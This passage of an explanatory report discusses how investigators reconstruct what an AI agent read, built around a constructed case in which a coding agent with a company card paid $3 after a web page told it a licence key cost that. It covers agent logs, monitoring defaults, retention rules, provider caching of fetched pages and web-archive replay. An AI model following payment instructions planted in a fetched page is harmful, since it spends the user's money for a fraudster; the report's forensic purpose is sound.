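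OpenClaw keeps no lasting copy of the full model input, which combines the conversation with standing instructions, memory files and other material. The investigator has to put it together again from parts:

- A report inside the session index may list the files that OpenClaw inserted and their lengths. Sometimes the report is absent, and sometimes it describes only the latest state.
- The transcript shows what the agent read from or wrote to its memory files, so earlier versions are partly recoverable. Changes that the user made directly in a file do not appear there.
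- Backups of the settings file carry a date and a software version, which gives an approximate history of the configuration.
- Special entries in the transcript mark the points where OpenClaw replaced earlier conversation with a summary.

The last of these could decide the licence-key case. If a summary came between the fetch and the payment, the investigator needs that summary as well as the page.

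OpenClaw can also start a sub-agent for part of a task, and the sub-agent has its own transcript. If the sub-agent read the documentation, the page will be in that transcript, and the main one may contain only a short result. The sub-agent's transcript also labels the main agent's instructions as messages from the user, so someone who opened it first might conclude that the developer had asked for the purchase.

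Some agent systems probably keep fewer records than OpenClaw. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of agents, whose developers had retired its runtime logging. That study recovered no structured records of tool use. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined three programs that run a language model on the user's own computer, Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, on Windows and Linux. The tests recovered prompt histories as readable text, but where the evidence was and how long it lasted differed between programs.

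### What monitoring software records by default

Companies that run agents as a service usually have software that monitors the system as it runs. Much of this software follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a set of labelled values. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specify which values to record when software calls a language model or runs a tool.

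For a model call, the conventions require the type of operation and the provider's name, and recommend items such as the responding model, the temperature and the number of input and output tokens. The input messages, output messages and system instructions are "opt-in", so the software leaves them out unless someone enables them. For a tool call, the conventions recommend the tool's name and the call's identifier, while the arguments and result are opt-in.

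With these defaults, Tuesday's record would show a model call, a tool called "fetch", another model call and a tool called "pay". It wouldn't contain the address of the page, since the address is one of the fetch tool's arguments. (A company that also logs ordinary web traffic may have the address there.) The token counts would give a faint clue. If the input grew by 6,000 tokens after the fetch, a candidate page with 400 tokens of text probably wouldn't account for all of the growth.

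OpenTelemetry leaves message content out by default because messages are often large and likely to contain sensitive information, storage costs money, and a company may want different people to have access to operational data and user data. Its conventions suggest recording content directly on spans mainly where volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, for example before a product's release. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, they recommend storing the content separately and keeping only a reference on the span.

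Separate storage can preserve the model input for investigators even when the monitoring system discards the span. Many monitoring systems keep only a sample of their spans to save space, and an incident can easily fall outside the sample. Under the conventions, a component that uploads content should run whether or not the system keeps the span.

Even an operator who has turned on content recording may not have the exact input. The conventions require messages to be recorded in the order the model received them, but they let the software filter or shorten them, and an upload component may alter messages before storing them. An investigator should ask for the settings that control these changes along with the files. Otherwise, a sentence that the monitoring software removed will look like one the model never received.

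Knowing that a company uses OpenTelemetry isn't enough to tell what it kept, because products record different things by default. Copilot in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, has one setting that turns on telemetry and another that captures content. Without the second, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the telemetry contains no prompt text or tool arguments, only data such as model names, token counts and durations. AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records both inputs and outputs by default once a developer has set up telemetry.

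| Item | OpenClaw's files | OpenTelemetry default | OpenTelemetry with content on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model input | In parts | No | Yes, unless filtered or shortened |
| Web response | Probably the tool's returned text | No | The tool's returned text |
| Request | Tool name and arguments | Tool name | Tool name and arguments |
| Times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Versions | Model, and software in settings backups | Model | Model |

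Neither system can be relied on for the raw response, with its headers and hidden markup. The research literature has a similar gap. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies, most of them about analysing agent logs and a smaller group about producing them. In the smaller group, records of inputs, outputs and running times were common, while records of the model's reasoning or the agent's permissions were less so. However, the survey counts a method as recording inputs and results if it stores, for example, a tool's arguments and output, so a method can qualify without storing the assembled model input.

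Most of the methods that Wang and colleagues survey run inside the agent's own software, but a few observe it from outside. AgentSight, for instance, places probes in the operating system and at the point where a program encrypts its traffic, so it can record exchanges with the model without any change to the agent. A sufficient record needs both kinds of method, because inside methods are well suited to recording the model input and outside methods to capturing raw web responses. Only a few methods in the survey combine the two. The survey covers published research, so it doesn't establish what commercial products do.

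### The argument over keeping everything

The case for full capture has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms come to light long after the agent acted.
2. By then, nobody can re-create what the model received.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which runs will matter.
4. Operators should therefore keep the complete model input for every run, and keep it for a long time.

The first premise is sound. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that screens and hires job candidates, whose bias might become apparent only after years of hiring or across many companies. They add that a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory, so the logs may need to outlast the agent that produced them. Small harms can also surface slowly. The bookkeeper in the constructed incident asked about the charge the next day, but one who waits for the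 monthly statement and checks it two weeks later could be asking 45 days after the payment.

The second premise holds for many inputs but not all. A documentation page may survive in a web archive, and a static page may still be online. But Wang and colleagues warn that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that the system did not record when it ran. This is clearly true of a page that changed overnight or a summary that a model wrote once.

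The third premise is too strong. Nobody can tell beforehand which run will cause an incident, but some kinds of run are clearly riskier than others. An operator has more reason to keep the logs of an agent with a company card for a long time than those of an agent that summarises the news.

Opponents of full capture worry first about private data. A model input can contain emails, medical questions, source code and anything else the user or the tools supplied. Chan and colleagues note that agent logs may count as personal data under laws such as the EU's GDPR. They add that if people hand more of their affairs to agents, the logs will record more of those people's lives, and governments or companies could use them for surveillance.

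Next comes cost, which depends a great deal on how the operator stores the text. An agent's input grows as it works because each step includes the earlier ones. If every step adds *k* tokens, then saving the whole input at each of *n* steps takes

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

If a run has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, saving the full input at every step takes 2.55 million tokens, or roughly 10 megabytes at four bytes per token. Saving each piece once, with a list of the pieces that went into each input, takes 100,000 tokens, or about 0.4 megabytes. A thousand such runs a day fill less than half a gigabyte. Screenshots and raw responses take more space, but for text, storage cost is a weaker objection than it first appears.

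The remaining objection to long retention is the risk of a breach, since a thief who copies a year of model inputs gets far more than one who copies a week of them. Murtuza's results illustrate this risk, because anyone who gets hold of a disk, not just an investigator, can read prompt histories stored on it as plain text.

Both cases can be right, because a record can be valuable and also do harm. For reconstruction, the deciding point is that they often concern different parts of the input. The investigator of the $3 payment mainly wants a public web page, while the privacy objection is strongest for the user's messages and files. An operator could therefore keep fetched public pages, which are the hardest evidence to replace, for a year and everything else for a month. This doesn't work for pages behind a login, such as a bank statement or a private inbox, and after the first month the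 investigator couldn't rule out a careless request by the user.

### Compromises and what they lose

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation begins, a recommendation modeled on existing practice. As of May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. This works when someone notices the harm before the default period ends. The bookkeeper who asks after 45 days is too late, and the two-year period probably wouldn't help, because a developer whose agent fell for a fraud has not obviously violated a usage policy.

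If the company's agent calls a model over the internet, the provider receives the whole assembled input, including the text of the fetched page, and may store it for a month. An operator with poor logs could use that time to ask the provider for a copy, or at least to ask the provider not to delete it.

They also suggest longer storage for agents in risky settings, even before anyone has reported an incident. Examples include agents that help with financial decisions, have access to accounts for online purchases, or view certain kinds of web page. The coding agent would qualify because of its card. But somebody has to notice when an agent's role changes. A company might classify a coding assistant as low-risk in January, give it a card in March and never revisit the classification.

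OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider stores no data by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest strict eligibility rules to limit misuse. Chan and colleagues found that Google's version of zero retention still kept logs for 72 hours. These terms cover only the provider's copy, so customers can keep their own logs, but a customer that keeps none has given up both copies.

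Chan and colleagues point out that a system can monitor an agent in real time without storing anything. Such a monitor might have stopped Tuesday's payment. But it can act only on problems it recognises at the time, and if it misses one, it leaves no record to investigate.

An operator could also store hashes in place of content. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same value, and changing one character gives a different one. An operator who kept the hash of Tuesday's page could confirm that an archived copy was identical, but could never recover the page from the hash. If the whole page were hashed, a new date in the footer would be enough to break the match. Hashing each paragraph separately would help, because "A licence key costs $3." would match wherever the investigator found it. Hashes do not guarantee privacy. If the hidden text is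 a four-digit code, anyone with the hash can compute all 10,000 possible hashes and see which one matches.

Redaction removes the sensitive parts of the text and keeps the rest, but whoever writes the rules has to guess what an investigator will need. A filter that deletes payment details to protect the company's card number would also delete the fraudster's wallet address, the best lead on the licence-key page. It is safer to store the full text and restrict who can read it. Chan and colleagues describe several ways to do this, such as releasing only statistics, removing the user's identity, or handing over specific records to someone who shows a compelling need. These limits protect users from curious staff and overreaching authorities, but protect them less from a thief who gets the whole store.

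### Retention periods and legal duties

| Record | Kept for | Terms as of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw runtime logs | 24 hours, then deleted at the next clean-up | Version 2026.2.2-3 | Gruber and Hilgert |
| Google, "no logging" service | 72 hours | 2024 | Chan and colleagues |
| Anthropic, default | 30 days | May 2025 | Ezell and colleagues |
| Anthropic, detected policy violations | Up to 2 years | May 2025 | Ezell and colleagues |
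| OpenAI and Anthropic, zero retention | Not stored by default | May 2025 | Ezell and colleagues |

Providers revise these terms, so an investigator needs the contract and policy that applied on the day of the incident.

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs from "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a matching duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

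As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those that form part of regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The applicable date therefore depends on the version of the Act in force at the time of the incident.

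Six months would be more than enough for the bookkeeper, but the duty covers "events", and for most systems Article 12 does not explicitly require the log to contain the full model input. A provider could keep six months of times and tool names, with no text from any web page, and argue that it had complied. The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which calls for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", but providers may not be able to reconstruct much of it if nobody kept the input.

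An ordinary coding assistant is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In the constructed incident, the company could have kept nothing from Tuesday without breaching any of these three articles.

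## Live page, search index or cache: which copy was read

If the company kept nothing from Tuesday, the investigator may try the website instead. Web servers normally keep an access log, a list of the requests they received, with the time, the address and the name that each requesting program gave. A fraudster is unlikely to hand over this log, but the owner of a hacked site might. The investigator can look for a request at 14:02 on Tuesday and try to find out what the server sent back, but this works only if the agent read the live page. If it read a copy that somebody else had collected earlier, there will be no request at 14:02, and the copy may differ from what the server was sending that day.

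### Four routes

In a live fetch, the fetch tool requests the page from the site while the user waits.

A search engine's index stores pages that its crawler, a program that visits sites automatically, collected earlier. An AI system that queries the index can receive a page's text without contacting the site.

A provider's cache is a store of pages that the AI company's own fetch tool has already requested, often to answer somebody else's question.

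The model may also be reproducing text from a copy of the page in its training data. That copy is not part of the model's input, so even a perfect reconstruction of the input won't show this. An investigator can rule it out if the page first went online after the model's training data ended.

| Route | Entry in the site's access log | When |
|---|---|---|
| Live fetch | A request from the fetch tool | Within seconds of the question |
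| Search index | A visit by the search engine's crawler | Often days or weeks earlier |
| Provider's cache | A request made for an earlier question | Minutes to days earlier, sometimes more |
| Training | A visit by a training crawler, or nothing recognisable if the data came from a third party | Before the training data ended |

The names in the log are an unreliable guide to the route, because a program can put any name in its user-agent string, the line of a request that identifies it. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's fetch tool identified itself as ChatGPT-User and Anthropic's as Claude-User, and each typically sent one request per question. xAI's tool, which identifies itself as an ordinary browser, sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of those requests at random and traced only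 38 to hosting companies, so a site owner would have trouble telling them from human visitors.

Even a truthful crawler name can leave the purpose of a visit unclear. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that Meta used the same two names for collecting training data and for fetching pages in response to a user, although its documentation listed a separate name for the second purpose.

### The canary token study

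One way to learn which route an AI system uses is to give every visitor a different version of a page and see which version appears in the system's answers. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each site had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a college, which the server filled with a different set of random values, called canary tokens, for each visitor. If Google's crawler is given a page that says a painter comes from New York, another crawler is given one that says Los Angeles, and a chatbot answers Los Angeles, the answer probably came from the second crawler's copy.

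Seiden and colleagues treated two requests as coming from the same visitor if they had the same user-agent string and came from the same network. A returning visitor received the same tokens as before.

The researchers submitted the sites to Google, Bing and Brave, waited two months, and questioned 22 chatbots in March and April 2026. They first described the person or company, asked for the details in the blanks, and told the chatbot to search the internet. To draw out copies that other crawlers had collected, they then asked whether it had found any variant sites. They linked a chatbot to a visitor if the chatbot's answers contained at least two of that visitor's tokens, from either one site or two.

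Seiden and colleagues filtered out 928 of the 2,325 tokens in the first round of answers. They discarded 618 because they were numbers or dates, which a chatbot might produce for unrelated reasons. They dropped another 207 because different visitors' tokens overlapped, 102 because one token was part of another (such as "Port" in "West Port"), and one because it fell below the threshold of two.

Eighteen of the 22 chatbots returned usable tokens. The other four, DeepSeek, GLM, Hunyuan and Liquid, often answered that they could find no such person or company.

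Ten of the 18 systems returned content that the sites had served only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. The paper's summary table includes an eleventh, Step-3, which returned such content only in a later round. Gemini and Copilot used their own companies' crawlers. The other eight, including Claude, Grok, Perplexity and Qwen, returned content collected by another company's crawler. Since any program can call itself Googlebot, Seiden and colleagues checked the source of these visits and found that all the Googlebot visits came from Google's network. Brave does not publish its networks, but snippets in its search results contained tokens that the sites had given to visitors from the same network as the supposed Brave crawler.

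Six chatbots returned content served to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers: ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar. The paper's text also gives the number as six, but its list omits Reka. Kimi's matches were spread across Chrome, Edge and several less common browsers, and Seiden and colleagues infer that it rotates through a long list of browser names.

The researchers then took ten of the sites offline. On the other ten, they added a robots.txt file, which specifies what crawlers may read, and used it to disallow all crawlers from the entire site. They repeated the questions after one week and after two. According to the paper's text and summary table, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned content in both conditions. The week-by-week tables show that Solar did too, which would make 13.

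The offline sites provide better evidence that chatbots used stored copies. Nobody can fetch a page from a site that is down, so any content from it came from a stored copy, and most of these chatbots were still returning content after two weeks. A site that bars crawlers with a robots.txt file is still reachable, so a crawler that ignores the file can fetch the page again. Granite, Llama and Nova returned content from the sites that barred crawlers but not from the offline ones. That would fit fresh fetches, though the two conditions used different sites. Duck.ai stopped returning content in both conditions.

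### The chance of a false match

A chatbot that has never read a site may invent a home town and hit a token by luck. Suppose a blank has *V* possible values, all equally likely, and each of *n* visitors received one at random. A value that the chatbot draws at random from the same pool matches at least one visitor's token with probability

1 − (1 − 1/*V*)ⁿ

The smallest pool in the study had 4,761 values, and the average site had about 592 visitors. The probability is therefore about 12%, so a single match is poor evidence.

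If the chatbot invents values for two different blanks, the probability that both match the same visitor's tokens is approximately

*n* × (1/*V*)² = 592 / 4,761² ≈ 0.003%

or about one in 38,000. Seiden and colleagues put the chance of a double match at around one in a million, using a round figure of 1,000 values per pool. But that is the chance of matching one visitor chosen beforehand, whereas they compared each answer with the tokens of every visitor. With 592 visitors, their round figure gives about 0.06%.

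These calculations assume that the values are independent and that the chatbot guesses only twice. If it invents all ten details for a site, there are 45 pairs that could match, and the chance rises to about 0.12%. The calculations also assume that every value is equally likely, which is doubtful for names, because a language model inventing a first name will choose John more often than most others. Two tokens are therefore rather weak evidence for the study's weakest links, such as the one between Solar and a visitor using Safari, which rests on two tokens from one site. Luck cannot explain the strongest links. For example, Claude's first-round answers contained 88 tokens, from all 20 sites, that the sites had given to Brave's crawler.

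### From twenty test sites to one conversation

Canary tokens work only if somebody plants them beforehand. The licence-key page had none, so the investigator can't use them to investigate Tuesday's payment. The study still lists routes worth checking for each chatbot, based on observations from one university network in the United States as of spring 2026.

Even on a page with tokens, a match identifies the visitor that fetched the copy but not the date. A crawler received the same values for as long as its user-agent string and network stayed the same, so an answer that contains them may come from a copy made last night or weeks ago. Knowing which chatbot gave the answer doesn't establish how it got the page either, since Grok returned content from Google's crawler and from two kinds of browser-like visitor. Missing tokens are weak evidence that the model didn't read the page, because a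 model can read a detail and leave it out of its answer.

The wording of the question probably also affects whether an AI system uses a search index or fetches the page. Seiden and colleagues described each person or company without giving the site's address, and Claude's answers contained only content from Brave's crawler. Chen and colleagues supplied the address, and their servers logged requests from Claude-User. Claude probably answered the first kind of question from a search index and used the fetch tool for the second. This fits Anthropic's documentation, which describes Claude fetching a page when a request concerns that specific page.

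The agent in the constructed incident searched and then opened a result, so its model input could have contained both an excerpt from a search index and the text from the fetch tool. The two could have been of different ages. If the $3 demand was in only one of them, the investigator needs to know which.

### How long fetch tools keep a page

An AI system that opens a web address may receive a stored copy instead of the live page. Chen and colleagues had one customer ask for a code on a new page, then had a different customer ask for another code on the same page. In every completed trial, the developer services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered the second customer without contacting the site. The second code had not appeared in the first answer, so the services must have stored the page and not only the answer. The ChatGPT and Claude apps also reused stored pages across two people's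 accounts.

To see how long the copies lasted, Chen and colleagues asked about pages, changed them, and asked again later. OpenAI's tool began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. The researchers then asked Anthropic's tool about some 90 frequently changing public homepages. It answered from a copy more than an hour old in 65% of cases, and more than a week old in 7%.

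A site can ask for fresher copies to be used by setting Cache-Control, a response header that states whether and for how long others may reuse a page. Chen and colleagues tried 19 settings, and none changed how OpenAI's or xAI's services behaved. Anthropic's tool began to respect one of them, "no-store", on the test sites on 17 October 2026, but for public pages with that setting it still often used copies at least a day old.

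The services also cache failures. When a test page returned an error and then recovered, Anthropic's tool kept reporting the error for the whole test, up to about 11 hours. An agent can therefore fail to read a page that was working when the agent requested it.

The providers' documentation mostly agrees with these measurements and indicates what an operator's saved responses may contain. Anthropic warns that its fetch tool caches pages and may not return the latest version. Each result includes a `retrieved_at` field, which records when the tool obtained the content, so an operator that saved complete responses can date the copy.

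A more recent edition of the documentation, Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具* (in Chinese), describes two settings that an investigator should ask about. One makes the tool bypass the cache. The other removes the text of fetched pages and their retrieval times from the response after a filtering program has processed them.

OpenAI's web search tool for developers has live access by default, but developers can restrict it to stored content. The response can list every address the model consulted, but the documentation doesn't mention a retrieval time. "Live" access seems to include recent copies, since Chen and colleagues observed copies being reused for 30 minutes.

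Some ChatGPT workspaces, mainly in organisations with strict data rules, search only stored pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that results may not show when a page was stored, and advises against using this mode for "audit-grade evidence of a page at a specific moment". The interface may not label the mode, so the investigator has to ask the workspace's administrator or OpenAI whether it was on.

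Google's *URL context* describes a fetch tool that checks an internal index first and fetches the page live only if the index doesn't have it. Google Cloud's *URL context* adds that the index may be out of date. Chen and colleagues saw only live fetches on their own sites. Their pages were new, and Google's developer service fetched them again for every question.

| Service | Default source | Retrieval time in the response |
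|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fetch tool | Stored copy if available | Yes |
| OpenAI, developer web search | Live access, with some reuse in tests | None documented |
| OpenAI, offline search in ChatGPT | Stored copies only | Not always |
| Google, URL context | Index first, then live fetch | None documented |
| xAI, developer interface | Reused copies in tests | None in tests |

In Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), a developer asked Claude about a table feature in Slack. Claude gave limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters and linked to the correct documentation page, but the page listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude repeated the lower figures each time the developer switched models and asked again. The developer concluded that an outdated cached copy was the most likely cause, though nobody confirmed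 this. To an investigator who didn't consider caching, Claude would appear to have invented the numbers and attributed them to a real source.

### What an access log can settle

Suppose attackers had added the licence-key instructions to an honest company's documentation site on Sunday. On Monday morning a stranger asks an AI service about the library, and the service fetches the page and stores it. The owner notices the break-in and cleans the site that evening. On Tuesday at 14:02 the developer's agent asks the same service for the page, receives the copy stored on Monday morning, and pays.

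The relevant entry in the owner's access log is an AI request from Monday, caused by a stranger's question. The log has no AI request on Tuesday, and the owner can prove that the page was clean all that day. An investigator who relied on those two facts would wrongly conclude that the page had nothing to do with the payment.

A missing log entry does not show that the agent didn't read the content. The investigator should search the log at least a week or two back, and further if the agent may have used a search index. The search should cover search engines' crawlers as well as AI companies' fetch tools, though it may still miss a tool that looks like an ordinary browser.

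A server log entry at the right minute doesn't prove that the model read the version served then. After OpenAI's tool had fetched an updated page from the test sites, about 60% of the follow-up answers still reflected the old version. With xAI, one question produces several overlapping requests. If the server answered them differently, investigators can't tell from its log which response reached the model.

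## Why the same page loads differently, and what replay recovers

A server can give two visitors different pages in the same second because the advertisements have changed or the owner is testing a new price on half the visitors. Ordinary variation is any difference between two loads of the same address that arises without an intent to treat AI systems differently. It complicates the investigation of the $3 payment because Wednesday's harmless page may differ from Tuesday's for an innocent reason, and a saved copy of Tuesday's page may display differently when somebody opens it.

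### Variation from the server

The simplest reason a page loads differently is that time has passed. Owners edit their pages, and a news site may replace its front page many times a day. Advertisements change even faster, because on many pages another company's server fills the ad space again on every load. *A comparison of web privacy protection techniques* (2017) reports tests from November 2016 on www.yahoo.jp, the site that varied most in a preliminary experiment. It took ten loads to bring the standard error of the average number of requests below 5%, and the paper suggests that changes in the advertisements may be the cause.

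Site owners also run A/B tests, which show half the visitors one version of a page and half another to see which sells more. A software company could legitimately show a $3 price to half its visitors and no price to the rest. *Parallel Performance-Energy Predictive Modeling of Browsers* (2020) lists such tests, along with advertising and changing content, among the reasons even consecutive requests can differ, but does not measure what share of the differences they cause.

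Cookies often decide which version of a page a visitor gets. A cookie is a small value that a site stores in the browser and receives back with each later request. It lets the site recognise a logged-in customer, remember a choice of language, or keep a visitor in the same group in an experiment. A fetch tool that starts without cookies looks like a new visitor every time, so it may get an introductory offer that the developer, as a returning visitor, no longer sees. Without a cookie, the site can choose the language from a request header that lists the user's preferred languages, but a fetch tool may send a different list from the user's browser, or none.

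Location matters too, and an AI company's fetch tool may run in a data centre far from the user. *The Blind Men and the Internet* (2019) notes that sites can respond differently to identical requests from different clients. Demir, Große-Kampmann and colleagues measured the effect in *Reproducibility and Replicability of Web Measurement Studies* (2023). They loaded pages from popular sites with 24 browser set-ups in three regions and counted trackers, which are third-party services that follow visitors from site to site. (Much of the research on variation is about privacy, so it counts trackers.) The average page contacted 6.9 trackers when loaded from the United States, 5.6 from Japan and 4.5 from the EU.

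They also repeated the measurement daily for twelve days. The number of tracking requests ranged from 58,951 to 80,274, while the number of companies' domains behind them varied by only 3.5%. The sites' own settings varied much less. Some pages send a header listing the sources the browser may load content from, and on 93% of those pages the list had the same meaning in every set-up.

### Variation in the browser

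Two browsers can receive identical bytes and still show different text, because scripts can use the clock and random numbers. Here is an invented example:

```html
<p id="price"></p>
<script>
  const afternoon = new Date().getHours() >= 14;
  const inTest = Math.random() < 0.5;
  document.getElementById("price").textContent =
    afternoon && inTest ? "A licence key costs $3."
                        : "No licence key is needed.";
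</script>
```

At 14:02 on Tuesday, this page has an even chance of showing a demand for money. An investigator who opens the saved file on Wednesday morning will not see the demand, however often they reload it. In the afternoon, each reload has an even chance of showing it, so the probability that five reloads all miss it is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Repeated reloading therefore reveals random differences but not those that depend on the time of day. The hour comes from the browser's time zone, which may differ from the developer's if the agent runs abroad. A fetch tool that runs no scripts would get an empty paragraph every time.

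The order of loading can also change the result. If two scripts write to the same paragraph, the page keeps the text from whichever runs last, and a slow connection can reverse their order.

Many pages load more content only when the visitor scrolls towards it. In *On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups*, Demir, Hörnemann and colleagues (2023) loaded the same pages in five Firefox set-ups at nearly the same time. A set-up that sent Page Down, Tab and End keystrokes loaded 34% more elements (such as scripts, images and embedded frames) than one that only waited.

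Clicks also change what a page loads, and agents click differently from people. Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents, conventional automated browsers and 26 human participants in *Beyond the Landing Page*. In a separate run on 445 sites, they told an agent to dismiss anything that covered the page. It explicitly accepted cookies 201 times and refused them once. Within ten seconds of a confirmed consent click, the page loaded scripts from an average of 9.2 new outside domains, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click.

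The moment of capture also matters, because a page can keep loading after a visitor starts reading. One of the agents Sakib and colleagues studied stayed for a median of 26.6 seconds on pages that human participants also visited, while the participants stayed for 6.8. The agent's browser recorded 1.71 times as many tracking companies. When the researchers cut each agent visit to the length of the matching human visit, the ratio fell to 0.95. For their other agent it fell only from 1.76 to 1.28, so visit length does not explain the whole difference. If an investigator's browser saves a page after seven seconds, the saved content may differ from what an agent read after 27.

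### How much variation affects the text

In the five-browser study by Demir and colleagues, which used Firefox versions from 2021, only 52% of elements appeared in all five loads of a page, and 24% appeared in just one. But one browser never scrolled, so elements that load only on scrolling could not appear in all five loads.

A fairer measure of unavoidable variation comes from the two browsers with identical settings. The researchers compared their loads with the Jaccard index,

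J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which divides the number of elements that two loads share by the number that appear in either. Two loads of 100 elements each, with 96 in common, score 96/104, or 0.92. That was the average for elements near the top of the loading chain, where the page itself or one of its first scripts requests them. For elements more than five steps down, the average was 0.75.

Most of the instability came from outside companies. Elements that a page loaded directly from its own site appeared in an average of 4.5 of the five browsers. The average was 3.9 for elements loaded directly from other companies and 3.3 for those loaded indirectly.

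Repeated loads of individual sites fit this pattern. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) found an average of 6.5 trackers per site after one visit and 7.8 after five. By contrast, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports that each of 25 loads of google.com produced 14 or 15 tracking requests before any click.

All these studies count requests and loaded elements, not words. Most of the variation they measured doesn't affect a fetch tool that extracts text from the HTML without running scripts, because the tool never loads the advertisements and trackers that cause it. A $3 demand that appears in the main text of a documentation page one day and not the next is therefore harder to explain as ordinary variation than a different advertisement, though an edit or an A/B test could still account for it. The five-browser study doesn't cover pages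 behind a login, because its browsers never logged in.

### What HAR and WARC files store

Ideally, an investigator would have a file from Tuesday with everything the page loaded. Two common formats for this are HAR (HTTP Archive) and WARC (Web Archive). According to *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), both store the headers and bodies of all requests and responses made while a page loads, along with details such as times. They differ in small ways; for example, only WARC removes duplicates.

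An investigator can read such a file to see the served responses, which is enough if the agent's tool took its text straight from the HTML. If scripts built the text, the investigator may need to replay the file, which means loading the page in a browser that takes every response from the file instead of the network. Replay runs the scripts again, and they may behave differently than they did the first time.

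A page can load differently because it uses random numbers or the clock, as in the invented price page. *A study of HTTP/2's Server Push Performance Potential* (2022) made repeated loads comparable by fixing the date, the random numbers and the size of graphical elements. The paper notes that a random number can also form part of an address that the page requests. In replay, the new number produces a new address, and the recording may have no response for it.

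Sometimes the file never contained the necessary response. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (2022) explains that web archives often miss some of a page's images, styles or scripts, and that archived pages may request the missing items repeatedly during replay. Replay may also combine pieces from different dates. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (2023) shows copies of CNN's front page from 2015 and 2016 that display the same top stories, even though an archive captured them months apart. On pages like this, a script fetches the content separately from the HTML, so a correct date for the HTML does not guarantee the date of the text displayed in it.

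Other pages need a live server. Hantke and colleagues describe a Google ad space that showed an ad after a few seconds on the live page but only a static logo in replay. Sites that use Cloudflare's bot protection also tended to run fewer browser functions in replay, probably because the file could not supply the responses that Cloudflare's checks required.

Turning scripts off makes a replay more predictable but may leave text out. *WebAnything* (2026) used this method to obtain reference text from saved pages, and describes the result as a product of replay, not a snapshot of the live text.

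### A page from 2010 in a modern browser

The same page can also load differently because browsers change. Hantke and colleagues consider a page archived in 2010 that arrived over an encrypted connection but loaded some of its scripts over an unencrypted one. Until 2015, Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, ran such scripts. Later versions block them because anyone on the network could have altered them in transit.

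A researcher who replays the 2010 page in a current browser will therefore count too few scripts and too many failed requests. The file is accurate and the browser correctly reports what it did, but the result does not match what a visitor experienced in 2010. If one of the blocked scripts had added an instruction to the page, that instruction would be missing from the replay.

Few investigations of AI agents involve pages that old. Over shorter periods the browser's version seems to matter less. In the five-browser study by Demir and colleagues, a version about ten months out of date differed from the current one no more than two identical browsers differed from each other. An investigator should still record the version, since the rules can change from one release to the next.

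### Recording what the browser did

Hantke and colleagues built a recorder, WebREC, that avoids the second run. It is a modified version of Chromium that saves each load as a .web archive containing three files:

- a screenshot from the end of the recording
- a HAR file with the resources the page fetched
- a graph of the page's behaviour, with the requests, the changes to the page and the scripts' calls to important browser functions, including which script was responsible for each

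For the page from 2010, the graph would have recorded whether the insecure script ran, and no later change in browsers could alter that.

To test the recorder, the researchers loaded about 10,000 popular sites and passed the traffic through programs that wrote HAR and WARC files, so all three formats described the same visit. Code inserted into each page counted calls to two groups of browser functions, one for styling and one for messages between parts of a page. The researchers then replayed the HAR and WARC files and counted the calls again. They compared the results for 8,150 sites, treating a function as a match if the site called it exactly as often during replay as in the original visit.

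| Format | Functions with the same number of calls | Average difference from the original visit |
|---|---|---|
| .web, read from the record | 93% | 0.7% |
| HAR, replayed | 54% | 13.9% |
| WARC, replayed | 54% | 13.3% |

Most of the mismatches for .web were cases in which WebREC recorded more calls than the inserted code could detect. The 54% shows that replay often fails to repeat what scripts did, so the replayed text may be wrong on any page whose text comes from scripts. The test did not compare text, so the 54% doesn't measure how much of a page's text replay gets wrong. A page can read correctly even if a styling function runs too few times.

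The advantage was smaller in another test, which looked for sites where scripts had added a certain kind of click-handling code. The inserted code found 1,644 such sites, the .web archives 1,515, the WARC replays 1,472 and the HAR replays 1,368. Replay is unnecessary for a simple list of what the page requested, and HAR does just as well. The request totals differed by less than 0.3% after the researchers removed requests the browser makes for its own purposes.

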